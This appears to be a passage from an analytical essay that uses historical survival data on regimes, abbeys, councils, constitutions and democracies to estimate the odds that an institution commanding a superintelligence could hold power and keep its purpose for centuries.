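An estimate of the risk based on the calm years after 1995 would therefore be too low. The data end in 2016, so they don't show whether the calm has lasted. If the pattern of the past two centuries continued, a 300-year plan would have to survive several waves.

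In the dataset, between about 80 and 180 regimes existed in any given year, and about 1,700 ended between 1789 and 2016. If the typical number was about 130, an average of just under 6% ended each year, which implies a half-life of roughly 12 years. This half-life is shorter than the 14 years for autocracies partly because Djuve and colleagues count smaller changes of rules as endings.

Countries differ greatly around that average. In data starting in 1789, Peru has had 41 recorded regimes and Japan six, or one every 6 years in Peru and every 38 in Japan. Djuve and colleagues also note that regimes are typically more fragile when young, which agrees with the evidence on constitutions.

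### How regimes end

Coups are the most common way for a regime to end, counting both military coups and those by other groups, such as royal relatives or party members. Change directed by the rulers themselves is the largest single category in Djuve and colleagues' data, slightly ahead of military coups. It includes turning a monarchy into a republic, altering the rules of succession and granting a colony self-rule. Deliberate liberalisation by a regime's own rulers is counted separately and comes third.

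War between states is the next most common cause, followed by foreign intervention. Popular uprisings and civil wars have ended fewer regimes than any of these. Assassinations and natural deaths of leaders are among the rarest causes. A struggle after a ruler's death would often appear in this dataset as a coup or a civil war, so this finding need not conflict with the danger of royal successions.

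The warning signs depend on how a regime ends. Low income is associated with uprisings but has no clear link to coups, while slow economic growth is associated with both. Regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features are especially prone to coups and to regime changes directed by their own rulers. None of these conditions strongly predicts defeat in war. Wealth and growth would offer only limited protection to an institution commanding a superintelligence, because a coup needs only a small group inside the government.

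The plan faces a different problem when the rulers themselves direct the change, because a machine that obeys the council would help it change the council's rules of succession, merge with another body or hand over power. Some of those changes might be improvements, but the machine's obedience would not protect against the rest.

The way an autocracy ends also affects what replaces it. Geddes and colleagues found that democracy followed fewer than one in five autocracies removed by force, but nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a rule change by insiders. Force contributed to more than 80% of personalist regime endings and more than 60% of dominant-party regime endings.

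One reason is that rulers have a lot to fear from losing power. After leaving office, 69% of personalist leaders went into exile or prison or were killed, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. A ruler who expects such an end has little reason to negotiate. The comparison does not prove that violence prevents democracy, since countries where rulers fall violently may also differ in other ways.

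Monarchy, the most durable type of autocracy, also had some of the worst endings. After 1945, autocratic monarchies ended in eight countries, and only Nepal then became a democracy. Long civil wars followed in Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan. Eight countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but a planner who chose a family to command the superintelligence because monarchies last would also have to consider what might follow the end of the family's rule.

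### Ruling parties and communist regimes

The evidence is mixed on whether a party, which can outlive its leaders, is a better model for a commanding institution than a family or a group of officers. *The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset* (Miller 2020) covers every autocratic ruling party from 1940 to 2015 and confirms that such parties stabilise autocracies. But *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes* (Meng 2019), which studied dictatorships from 1946 to 2008, found that most ruling parties did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader.

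Both findings can be true if a few strong parties last for decades and many weak ones depend on one person. A party's origin helps to distinguish the strong from the weak. In Miller's data, parties that won power in a revolution or that a foreign country imposed lasted longest, while those that came to power through elections lasted the shortest. A party that fought its way to power may have built a disciplined organisation before it governed, which a party that won an election had less need to do. The elected party had also left in place elections that could remove it.

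A commanding institution founded by treaty would not closely resemble either kind. But if a single admired founder held it together, Meng's result would be a warning about its first change of leader, which would be its most important test.

The communist parties are the best-known examples of durable rule, but such rule can end suddenly. Geddes and colleagues count 16 communist countries in 1988. Within a few years, five of them had ceased to exist, including the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Afghanistan had fallen under the control of warlords, and five others had become democracies. The old regime survived in only five.

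All five are still in power.

| Country | Start of communist rule | Age in December 2026 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1948 | 78 |
| China | 1949 | 77 |
| Vietnam | 1954, in the north | 72 |
| Cuba | 1959 | 67 |
| Laos | 1975 | 51 |

North Korea and China have now outlasted the Soviet Union, where communists ruled for 74 years. The average age of the five surviving communist regimes would be a poor guide to how long a new one could expect to last, because it excludes the regimes that fell and we don't yet know how long the survivors will last.

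From 1988 to 2026, 5 of 16 communist regimes survived, equivalent to a constant risk of about 3% per year. But the 11 losses came close together, and there have been none since. Hardly any communist regimes had ended in the forty years before 1988, so someone estimating the risk then would have expected most of the 16 to last for decades more. Several of the regimes had depended on Soviet support, so the 11 losses are closer to one large event than to 11 separate ones. The 3% rate is therefore much less certain than it would be if it came from 16 independent cases.

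In Cuba, as in Iran, you may not be able to tell who is in charge from an institution's age. Cubadebate's *Partidos de Cuba y Vietnam intercambian experiencias sobre procesos de transformación* (2026) reported that Cuba's Communist Party was still receiving official delegations from Vietnam's in November 2026. But The Rio Times' *Who Holds Real Power in Cuba* (2026) also lists the military company GAESA and the circle around the Castro family among those who hold power. According to Santos's *Raúl Castro in 2026, Cuba's Government Explained* (2026), Raúl Castro, who is 95, holds no office but still anchors the one-party state.

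## Long-lived institutions and how much they changed

A defender of the plan can reply that some institutions have lasted far longer than average, and that a carefully designed council might too. The Great Council of Venice met for more than six centuries. The papacy, the Japanese imperial house, a few Benedictine abbeys and the oldest universities still exist after eight centuries or more.

But besides a surviving name, the plan needs a stable rule for who belongs to the institution, the power to command, and a lasting purpose. The table shows how each of these fared.

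| Institution | Name | Membership rule | Power to command | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Council of Venice | about 1172 to 1797 | hereditary from 1297, with exceptions | smaller councils took over much of it | governing Venice, to the end |
| Papacy | since Roman times | Roman clergy and people chose the pope; cardinals since the eleventh century | ruled central Italy until 1870, now only Vatican City | religious leadership throughout |
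| Japanese imperial house | since the sixth century at the latest | one family; men only since 1889 | others ruled for most of the thousand years before 1868; none since 1947 | from government and ritual to ritual and symbolism |
| Benedictine abbeys | five centuries or so on average | monks admit new monks and elect the abbot | only over their own house and lands | monastic life under one written rule |
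| University of Oxford | since about 1096 | Anglican men only for long periods; women became full members in 1920 | none over the state | from training mainly clergy to teaching and research in most fields |

The Great Council is the closest of the five to a commanding council. In 1297 it restricted membership to families that had recently held seats, and this hereditary rule lasted 500 years. But the council admitted 30 new families after a war in 1381, and from 1646 it sold seats to pay for wars against the Ottomans. It lost power long before its membership shrank. The Senate came to run foreign policy, and the Council of Ten, founded in 1310, took charge of state security, which left the Great Council mainly with electing officials.

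Venice's Great Council voted to dissolve itself in May 1797, when Napoleon's army had reached the edge of the lagoon. Only 537 members attended, short of the required quorum of 600, so a machine bound by the council's rules would have had grounds to ignore the vote.

The papacy shows how a stable election rule can produce two commanders. In April 1378 the cardinals elected Urban VI. By September most of them had declared that election invalid and chosen Clement VII. Europe had two rival popes, and later three, until 1417. A machine told to obey "the pope whom the cardinals elect" would have had two candidates, because the cardinals had elected both.

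Japan's imperial family lasted but mostly did not govern. Regents from the Fujiwara family ruled on behalf of emperors from the ninth century, and military rulers called shoguns did so from the twelfth. The imperial family may have survived partly because anyone who wanted power could replace the regent or shogun and leave the emperor on the throne. It also split in the fourteenth century, when two branches each had their own emperors for more than fifty years.

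Abbeys and universities never held supreme power, so rivals had less reason to seize them. Across the five cases, the institutions that kept their names longest tended to have the least power to command. The cases were hand-picked and can't establish a rule, but they give little support to the idea that an institution could hold supreme power for as long as these kept their names.

### Benedictine abbeys

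The abbeys are the only group here for which researchers have counted the failures as well as the survivors. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They lasted 604 years on average.

That figure overstates how long the abbeys lasted because it adds together the separate periods of houses that closed and later reopened. Weltenburg in Bavaria counts as one abbey that lasted 1,092 years, a total that combines four periods. Hungarian raids ended the first in about 900, an Augustinian takeover ended the second in 1123, and the Bavarian state ended the third when it closed the abbey in 1803. The present abbey dates from 1913.

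Rost and colleagues made a stricter count. They ignored the years before 1000, when Benedictine monasticism had not yet taken a distinct form, and treated a refounded abbey as a new institution unless the closure was temporary. They counted 150 foundations, which lasted 463 years on average.

| How the foundation ended | Foundations | Share | Average lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still open | 25 | 17% | 287 |
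| Outside forces, such as the Reformation or state closure | 79 | 53% | 568 |
| Voluntary closure | 6 | 4% | 540 |
| Mismanagement | 20 | 13% | 387 |
| Conversion into another kind of church body | 11 | 7% | 313 |
| Failure of control, including hostile takeover | 9 | 6% | 325 |

The last three rows are the internal failures. Together they account for 40 foundations, or about 26%.

The 463-year average underestimates lifespan because it counts the 25 surviving houses at their current ages. The 150 houses lasted about 69,400 years in total and 125 of them ended, which gives a mean lifespan of 555 years if the risk of ending is constant over time. That is far longer than the average for states, dynasties or constitutions.

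The odds for the plan are even better if only internal failures are counted. A superintelligence might protect its commanders from armies and hostile governments, leaving only internal dangers. Forty internal failures in 69,400 years is one per 1,735 years. At that rate, an institution would have an 84% chance of lasting 300 years without an internal failure, which is higher than any other lifespan record in the earlier sections implies.

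That 84% should be treated with caution because it counts closures by outside forces as censoring, which works only if those forces were as likely to close healthy abbeys as weak ones. They probably were not. The study lists the Reformation as the cause of Biburg's end in 1554, but also records that its community had died out after disciplinary and financial trouble. Rost and colleagues call their 26% a maximum, yet they accept that excessive wealth and a bad reputation may have turned politicians against the abbeys. If so, some of the 79 outside closures were partly internal failures.

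The sample also leaves out some early failures. The stricter count excludes fourteen of the 133 abbeys, apparently because they had closed by about 1000, and even the full sample includes only monastic houses that became independent abbeys.

The abbeys also had outside oversight, which an institution in sole command of a superintelligence would lack because it would have no higher authority. Rost and colleagues credit the abbeys' stability largely to internal controls. A candidate lives in the monastery for some months, then spends a year as a novice and three more under temporary vows, and the community votes on whether to keep him. Full members elect the abbot and decide important business. But these controls sometimes failed, for instance when the abbot and the monks enriched themselves together, and the abbeys then depended on outsiders. Monks from other houses carried out regular inspections,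 called visitations, and the abbeys answered to church courts and ultimately to the pope.

*The corporate governance of Benedictine abbeys* (2010), the journal version of the study, adds that the monastic model tends to promote groupthink and risks dictatorship. Both problems would matter more in a body with supreme power.

Closures forced from outside came in waves, as regime breakdowns did. In the study's list, nearly 60 abbeys closed between 1802 and 1812, when German rulers took over church property. Of the German abbeys open in 1800, only the Scottish house of St. Jakob in Regensburg survived this wave, and it closed in 1862. Someone who estimated the risk in 1790 from the previous century of records would have expected most of these abbeys to last centuries longer.

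### What a list of survivors leaves out

Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions founded by 1520 that still existed in recognisable form. About 70 were universities. The rest included the Catholic Church, the parliaments of Britain, Iceland and the Isle of Man, and several Swiss cantons.

Kerr's list can't show how likely an institution was to survive, because it leaves out the ones that failed. If there were 100 comparable institutions in 1520, then 85% survived. If there were 100,000, counting every guild, town council, monastery and small principality, fewer than one in a thousand did. Failed universities need to be counted too, although the list may make universities look durable. Revolutionary France abolished all of its universities in 1793, including the one in Paris, which had been among the most important in medieval Europe.

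Of the 25 abbeys open today, 19 date from 1834 or later, as new foundations or revivals of old ones. Just over a hundred of the abbeys in the stricter count were founded before 1200. Only five of these, or about 5%, have stayed open to the present without a long break: Disentis, Einsiedeln, Engelberg, Marienberg and Muri, which moved to a new site after the canton of Aargau closed it in 1841. If abbeys had closed at a constant rate, with a mean lifespan of 555 years, about 20 of these would have survived, so the waves of closure did more damage than the average suggests.

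The hundred or so abbeys that closed had careful recruitment, elected abbots and a respected written rule, just as those five did. A historian who studied only the five might wrongly conclude that these features explain their survival. Location probably helped Disentis, Einsiedeln and Engelberg survive, since they are in Switzerland, outside the lands where German rulers took over church property. But St. Gall and Rheinau were Swiss too, and they closed for political reasons in 1805 and 1862. Marienberg, in the Alps, closed in 1808 and counts as a survivor only because it reopened eight years later.

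Chance alone also produces some very old institutions if enough of them start. Suppose 10,000 institutions face a constant 1% annual risk of ending, so that they last 100 years on average. About 25 of them will reach the age of 600, and the oldest will probably reach 900 or more. Members of these survivors might well credit their constitution or traditions, although all 10,000 institutions faced the same risk. The Great Council's 625 years therefore show that an institution can last that long, but not how likely a new council is to do so.

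### Shrinking before the end

An institution can also lose much of its power while it still exists, and for empires, changes in size are a rough measure of this. Ciliberti estimated the size of 168 empires over time by counting how many modern countries each one covered. To compare empires with different lifespans, he rescaled each lifespan to run from 0 at the founding to 1 at the end.

On average, an empire starts at about two-thirds of its maximum size, grows for the first 80% of its life and shrinks during the last 20%. When it falls, it is still about as large as its lifetime average.

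This average combines two patterns. Empires that lasted less than about 300 years grew to roughly one and a half times their starting size and stayed that size until they collapsed. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably over the last fifth of their lives, which is about a century for an empire that lasted 500 years.

If the pattern is real, changes in territory gave no warning that most empires were about to end, since more than half of those in the data lasted less than 300 years. A planner therefore could not treat stable territory as a sign of safety. People living in a long-lived empire also could not know that its last fifth had begun, because that depends on when the empire will end.

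The measure is too coarse to settle the matter. An empire that lost half of what is now one country would show no change. For an empire that lasted a century, the last fifth is only 20 years, which a historical atlas may skip over, so short-lived empires may have shrunk without it appearing in the data. Selection may also explain part of the pattern in the long-lived group, because an empire that survives a loss of territory has a longer life and more years of decline to record.

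Ciliberti is inconsistent about when empires peak. A peak 80% of the way through an average life of 300 years would come at about 250 years, but his conclusion says that empires peak after roughly one century. The second figure is close to his model's 90-year growth timescale, which describes the period of fastest expansion rather than the age at the peak. The finding about the last fifth does not depend on either number.

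An empire's territory is also weak evidence of whether its rulers kept its founders' aims, because they can abandon those aims without losing a province or keep them after losing half the provinces. Constitutional texts provide the closest thing to a measurement of how aims change.

### How fast constitutional texts change

Most surviving constitutions have been amended, so it matters how much amendments change them. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 attributes. A new constitution correlates with the one it replaced at 0.53, where 1 means a perfect match. When a country amends its constitution, the text after that year's amendments correlates with the earlier text at 0.98.

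These two figures give a rough exchange rate. If every year of amendments multiplies the similarity by 0.98, independently of earlier changes, then after n such years the similarity to the original is 0.98^n. This reaches 0.53 when

n = ln(0.53) / ln(0.98) ≈ 31

About 31 years with amendments would therefore change a constitution as much as one replacement does.

The assumption behind this number is weak because amendments are not independent of one another. The United States banned alcohol by one amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban by another in 1933, so two changes took the text back to where it had been. A ruling party that keeps amending in one direction would move the text away from the original faster. The averages also mix very different events. South Korea has rewritten its whole constitution several times through the amendment procedure, while Afghanistan made minor changes in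 1990 and called the result a new constitution.

The estimate of 31 years of amendments should also be read as "a few dozen", for two numerical reasons. The 0.98 is rounded, and true values between 0.975 and 0.985 would give anything from 25 to 42 years. Similarity may not fall towards zero, because even unrelated constitutions share features such as a legislature and a list of rights. If two unrelated texts typically correlate at 0.3, the estimate rises from 31 to 38.

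The number is still useful for comparing amendment with replacement. Elkins and colleagues recorded 1,677 amendments, or about one for every seven years in their main sample. At that pace, a country would take about 230 years to accumulate 31 years with amendments. In that time, a typical country would replace its constitution ten times. Replacement therefore accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the change in constitutional texts. A charter that avoids replacement for a century would still correlate with the original at about 0.76.

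A surviving charter usually keeps most of its content, which is moderately good news for the plan. But the recommended design makes survival weaker evidence that the content is mostly intact, because constitutions that are easy to amend last longer and also change faster. A charter amended every second year would change as much in about 60 years as if it had been replaced once, and in 300 years as if it had been replaced nearly five times, yet it would still count as a single unbroken institution.

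A constitution's text also only partly determines who rules. Elkins and colleagues found that only a third of the constitutions in force specify how legislators are selected. Courts can reinterpret a clause while its wording stays the same. Countries that become more authoritarian adopt a new constitution within three years in only about a third of cases. Colombia, for example, has gone through several changes of regime under one constitution.

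### How fast democracies erode

Countries that slide from democracy towards autocracy provide better evidence of how fast institutions drift. Their governments usually keep the parliaments, courts and elections that are supposed to make them answerable to the public, but stop being answerable.

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions and combines their answers into scores from 0 to 1. Its dataset *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)* uses these scores to date periods of sustained change, and the latest version, 16.0, runs to the end of 2025. Under the rules in *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, an episode of decline begins when a country's score for electoral democracy drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total drop is at least 0.1. The episode ends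 when the score stops falling for about five years or clearly recovers.

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found in *Democracy Report 2026* that 44 countries were in decline at the end of 2025. They write that countries in the current wave have typically taken about a decade to decline substantially. The table gives examples, using a broader score that also covers courts, legislatures and civil liberties.

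| Country | Last year before the decline | Fall in score by 2025 | Average fall per year | Year democracy ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2009 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2018 |
| Serbia | 2009 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 2014 |
| Mexico | 2019 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 2024 |
| Greece | 2019 | 0.20 | 0.03 | still a democracy |
| United States | 2023 | 0.22 | 0.11 | still a democracy |

The three countries that stopped being democracies took between five and nine years to do so. Mexico kept its 1917 constitution throughout. Democracy in the United States declined much faster than usual, with most of the decline in 2025. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger decline in a single year, and five of those six had military coups. Elections in the United States are largely unaffected so far, while Congress's ability to restrain the president has weakened most.

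Democracies that begin a serious decline often become autocracies. Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies at the start, and 15 of these (54%) have since become autocracies. That share is too low as a final figure because the outcomes of the other 13 are not yet known, and eight of them joined the list only in the past two years. Maerz and colleagues studied 96 episodes of decline in democracies between 1900 and 2019. Of the 84 with known outcomes, 65 (77%) ended in the breakdown of democracy.

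These shares overstate the danger for a democracy that has only begun to slip. The data include a decline only once the score has fallen by 0.1, so they omit countries that recovered before then. Some countries recover later too. Poland's decline began in 2015 and reversed after the 2023 election, though in 2025 its score was still below its earlier level. The scores also rest on experts' judgement, so shared pessimism among experts could make recent declines look steeper than they were.

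The timing of coups is another reason not to use a visible seizure of power as the test of failure. Maerz and colleagues found that coups during these declines usually came towards the end. More than a third of the episodes that finished in breakdown had at least one coup, while the democracies that survived had no successful ones. Most of the damage was domestic and started years before any military action. Wars with other countries were rare, and India's 1971 war with Pakistan was the only case since 1946.

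Slow declines are also hard to recognise while they are happening. V-Dem added Croatia and Cambodia to its list only with the data for 2025, although it dates the start of their declines to 2012 and 2015. Even well-funded outside observers needed a decade or more to be confident of the trend. A machine might notice a decline in its own commanders sooner, but if it were obedient, it would have no authority to act on it.

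This evidence establishes the speed of erosion better than its frequency, and it doesn't give the yearly chance that erosion begins. Ninety-six episodes in 120 years is not a large number across all the world's democracies, and the regime data also show that strong democracies seldom break down.

### How long a purpose lasts compared with a name

For the abbeys, we can directly compare how long the institution lasted with how long it kept its founding purpose. The 11 conversions turned monasteries into collegiate churches, whose members could own private property. Monks had renounced such property, so this was a formal departure from the founding purpose, but the institution often survived. Ellwangen was an abbey for about 700 years, became a collegiate church in 1460 and lasted in that form until 1802.

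The average abbey lasted 555 years if a conversion counts as an ending, and about 610 if it does not. By this measure, the purpose lasted roughly nine-tenths as long as the institution. That is an upper estimate, because it misses every abbey that fell into luxury for a few generations without changing its legal form. Rost and colleagues describe periods when monks held a great deal of private wealth and say the order always returned to its rule afterwards, but they do not measure how long those periods lasted.

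Other cases are much less favourable. Japanese emperors held real power for perhaps a quarter of the time their family has held the throne. In Hungary, Serbia and Mexico, elected government gave way to autocracy in less than ten years while the state continued. Across all the examples, an institution's purpose lasted anywhere from a small fraction of the time its name did to nearly as long, and the evidence is too thin to say what is typical. The abbeys that did best had a written rule, members who had chosen to live by it, and outside inspectors.

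Endowed foundations could provide more evidence, since each has a founder's written instructions and decades of accounts showing how the money was spent. Courts in England and the United States can also redirect an endowment whose original purpose has become impossible, under a doctrine called cy-près, and their rulings show when this happened. But nobody appears to have used these records to calculate a yearly rate of drift from founders' instructions.

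The same gap exists for ruling councils, company boards and international organisations. A researcher could fill it by taking every body of one kind founded in a given period, including those that failed, and comparing each one's decisions with its charter every ten years. Until someone does, the lifespan of an institution's name is only an upper limit on how long its purpose is likely to last. A planner who has an estimate of a body's chance of surviving 300 years should expect a lower chance that it will still serve its founders' aims then, but no existing data show how much lower.

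## Turning the record into odds over several centuries

The constant-hazard formula, S(t) = exp(-t/m), converts the average lifespan m of a group of past institutions into the chance that a new one lasts t years. The table below applies it to the main groups in the record. The results assume that a new institution would face the same yearly risk as the old ones, so they leave out any effect a superintelligence might have on that risk.

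| Past institutions | Input | Chance of lasting 300 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benedictine abbeys | mean of 555 years | 58% | 41% | 17% |
| Ciliberti's 168 empires | mean of 298 years | 37% | 19% | 3.5% |
| Arbesman's 41 ancient empires | mean of 220 years | 26% | 10% | 1% |
| Kemp's empires of over a million square kilometres | mean of 155 years | 14% | 4% | 0.2% |
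| 31 major Chinese dynasties | mean of 98 years | 5% | 0.6% | 1 in 27,000 |
| Autocratic monarchies since 1946 | 2% fail each year | 0.2% | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 590 million |
| National constitutions | half-life of 18 years | 1 in 104,000 | 1 in 230 million | under 1 in a billion |
| Autocratic regimes since 1946 | half-life of 14 years | 1 in 2.8 million | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion |

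In every group except the abbeys, a new institution has less than an even chance of lasting 300 years. The row for empires applies if a national government is in command, the row for dynasties if a ruling family is, and the row for constitutions if a council with a charter is.

The rows also measure the time until different kinds of events. A constitution can end while the same people stay in power, so its row understates the council's odds of survival. The row for abbeys probably overstates the odds of survival, because fewer old abbeys have survived than a constant rate predicts.

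Sampling error matters much less than the choice of which type of institution to use. With 168 empires, the true mean lifespan could plausibly be from about 250 to 345 years, which puts the chance of lasting 300 years between 30% and 42%. Using constitutions instead of empires makes that chance tens of thousands of times smaller.

### How much the shape of the curve matters

For states and empires, the dispute about ageing barely affects the odds of lasting 300 years, but it matters more at 1,000 years. If the yearly risk rises fivefold over the first two centuries and then levels off, with the mean lifespan still at 298 years, the chance of lasting 300 years is 38%, compared with 37% if the risk is constant. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is 1.7%, half the figure for constant risk.

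The shape matters far more for constitutions, because 300 years is nearly 17 times their half-life. Elkins and colleagues estimated that 50% of constitutions survive to age 18 and 19% to age 50. A constant hazard that matches the figure for age 18 predicts only 15% at age 50. A Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(-(t/L)^k), can pass through both points if

k = ln[ln(0.19) / ln(0.50)] / ln(50/18) ≈ 0.86

Because k is below 1, the risk falls with age. The chance of lasting 300 years becomes about 1 in 2,200, nearly fifty times as high as it would be if the risk were constant.

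A small change in the data can matter almost as much. Elsewhere in the same paper, Elkins and colleagues put the share of constitutions remaining after 50 years at 25%. A Weibull curve through that point has a k of 0.68 and gives 1 chance in 107 of lasting 300 years. Raising the share that survive to age 50 by six percentage points therefore improves the odds of reaching age 300 about twentyfold.

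The next table adds a fourth curve for a mixture of constitutions, in which 20% face a constant annual risk of 1% and the other 80% face one of 4.9%.

| Curve | Lasting 18 years | 50 years | 100 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 50% | 15% | 2% | 1 in 104,000 |
| Weibull, k = 0.86 | 50% | 19% | 5% | 1 in 2,200 |
| Weibull, k = 0.68 | 50% | 25% | 11% | 1 in 107 |
| Mixture of two constant hazards | 50% | 19% | 8% | 1 in 100 |

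The oldest constitutions provide a rough check. At least about 6% of those written a century or more ago lasted 100 years. This counts against the constant hazard but doesn't clearly favour any one of the other three curves.

All four figures for 300 years go far beyond the data. Elkins and colleagues stopped estimating the hazard rate at age 50 because too few constitutions remained after that. Their records begin in 1789, so they could not have observed any constitution for 300 years. Sweden's lasted 165 years before a new one replaced it in 1974. A different mixture, in which a tenth of constitutions have a risk of only 0.2% per year, fits the points at 18 and 50 years about as well and gives a 5.5% chance of lasting 300 years, or 1 in 18. The data are enough to conclude that few constitutions will last that long, but not to estimate the share reliably.

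### Sturdy and fragile institutions in the same sample

A group's average risk can fall with age even if no member becomes safer, because the fragile members tend to fail first. In the mixture in the table, sturdy constitutions make up 20% at the start, 63% of the survivors after 50 years and 92% after a century. The average risk falls from 4.1% per year to 2.4% and then 1.3%, and eventually settles at 1%.

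Real samples of institutions are almost certainly mixed in this way. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging*, a review of laboratory methods, reports that even genetically identical animals in controlled conditions fall into groups that age differently, and constitutions differ from one another far more than those animals do.

The same pattern appears in written text. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) fitted Weibull curves to six kinds of Wikipedia content and found k between 0.17 and 0.35, so the risk of a change fell steeply with age. According to the paper, this is consistent with selection, since the volatile facts that survive many edits are those that editors have repeatedly approved.

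A falling hazard in a sample is therefore weak evidence that institutions learn to survive. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains that researchers could separate the two explanations by inspecting each object closely or by running repeated experiments on one of them. Historians can inspect an institution's rules and finances, but they can't found the same institution repeatedly to see how long it lasts.

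A planner's uncertainty about the risk affects the odds in the same way as a mixture does. Suppose a planner gives a new charter a 99% chance of being as fragile as an ordinary constitution and a 1% chance of being as sturdy as a Benedictine abbey. The charter's chance of lasting 300 years is then about 1 in 170, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that it is as sturdy as an abbey. The chance would be 1 in 104,000 only if the planner were certain of the yearly risk, which nobody should be.

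This helps the defender of the plan, because over long periods a small chance that an institution is exceptionally durable can outweigh everything else in the estimate. But the defender then has to justify that small chance, and a table of lifespans cannot show which group a new institution belongs to.

### The yearly risk that the plan needs

A planner can also start from the odds the plan needs and work back to the yearly risk. To have a 90% chance of lasting 300 years with a constant hazard, an institution needs a yearly risk of

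-ln(0.90) / 300 ≈ 0.00035

or about 1 in 2,850. The risk for past empires was 1 in 220 in Arbesman's data and 1 in 298 in Ciliberti's, so the new institution would have to be roughly 10 to 13 times safer.

| Chance wanted | Yearly risk needed for 300 years | For 500 years | For 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 430 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 1,440 |
| 90% | 1 in 2,850 | 1 in 4,750 | 1 in 9,500 |
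| 99% | 1 in 29,850 | 1 in 49,750 | 1 in 99,500 |

An institution with a yearly risk of 1 in 2,850 would be about 5 times safer than the abbeys, 57 times safer than modern autocratic monarchies and 110 times safer than constitutions. Even the abbeys' yearly risk of failing from internal causes alone, about 1 in 1,735, is too high to meet that standard.

It would also be very hard to show that an institution had reached this level of safety. To be 95% confident that the annual risk is no higher than 1 in 2,850, researchers would need about 8,500 institution-years without an ending, equivalent to 85 similar councils each lasting a century.

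Surviving its first century would be weak evidence that a council has the required risk. Suppose a planner thinks the council is equally likely to have that risk or the risk of Ciliberti's empires. Its chance of surviving the century is 97% at the required risk and 71% at the empires' risk. If it survives, the planner's confidence that it has the required risk should rise only from 50% to 57%.

### Gott's argument from present age

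The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its present age alone. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed the timing of his visit was not special. He therefore had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life.

If he was at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and it had another 24 years to go. If he was at the end, three-quarters had passed and it had two years and eight months left. Gott gave the Wall a 50% chance of falling between those limits, and it fell 20 years later. He published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is that an observer should not assume a special position.

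The general rule follows from the same reasoning. If something's age is t and an observer arrives at a random point in its life, then

P(it lasts at least another Y × t) = 1 / (1 + Y)

For example, a 50-year-old institution has a 1 in 7 chance of lasting another 300 years, because 300 is six times 50. With 95% confidence, its remaining life is between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age.

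Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports a test of the 95% range on the 313 heads of state and government in office on the day the *Nature* paper appeared. If we assume that no leader stays in office past age 100, 312 of the cases were settled by 2003. The range was right in 295 of them, or 94.6%.

However, ranges this wide are seldom wrong. When the rule was applied to Bill Clinton, he had been president for 127 days, and the predicted range for his remaining time in office was 3 days to more than 13 years. He served almost eight more years, which is within that range.

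The physicist Carlton Caves objects to the logic. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, agrees that a random observer has an even chance of arriving in the first half of something's life. But this holds only while the observer doesn't know its age. Once the age is known, the chance of lasting another x years is

S(t + x) / S(t)

which is the share of things that reached age t and then lasted at least x years more. This matches Gott's rule only if the yearly risk at every age is 1 divided by that age, such as 1% at age 100 and 0.5% at age 200.

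In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and picked the six that were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six, Caves offered Gott 2-to-1 odds on a $1,000 bet that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

Gott replies that the rule applies to a random dog, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. This defends the rule as a description of the whole group, but a planner wants a forecast for one institution of known age, the kind Caves offered to bet on.

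The rule is more reasonable when the observer knows nothing else. Gott cites an example from the philosophers Monton and Kierland, in which an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers and finds a clock beside each one showing how long it has been erupting. It seems sensible to expect a geyser that started ten minutes ago to stop sooner than one that started ten years ago. Caves accepts the rule for cases like this, where the observer cannot identify any typical timescale.

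*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) suggests that human institutions have a typical timescale of a generation, about 30 years, or a human lifetime, because their managers and supporters change over such periods. The paper's example is the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, so Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of publishing for another 123 years. With a constant 1 in 60 risk of closing each year (a 60-year timescale), the chance is 13%. If the risk falls with age but the 60-year timescale still has some effect, the chance is 31%.

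Gott accepts that estimates based on recorded lifespans may be more accurate, and recommends his rule mainly for cases with no such data, such as the lifespan of an intelligent species. Since researchers have recorded the lifespans of hundreds of states, regimes and constitutions, a planner has little reason to rely on age alone.

### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have more life ahead of them. It is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians were said to discuss how long their careers would last. In the version the writer Nassim Taleb popularised, a book that has been in print for forty years can expect another forty. Taleb links the effect to things that grow stronger under stress.

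Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows that the effect can appear without any such strengthening. Suppose an institution has a constant yearly risk, but nobody knows what it is, and every value between 0 and some maximum K seems equally likely. The chance of surviving to age t, averaged over all these values, is

S(t) = (1 - exp(-Kt)) / (Kt)

When t is large, this is close to 1/(Kt), and the estimated yearly risk is close to 1/t, consistent with Gott's rule. The estimate falls as t grows because the institution's survival is evidence against the higher risks, not because the institution has changed.

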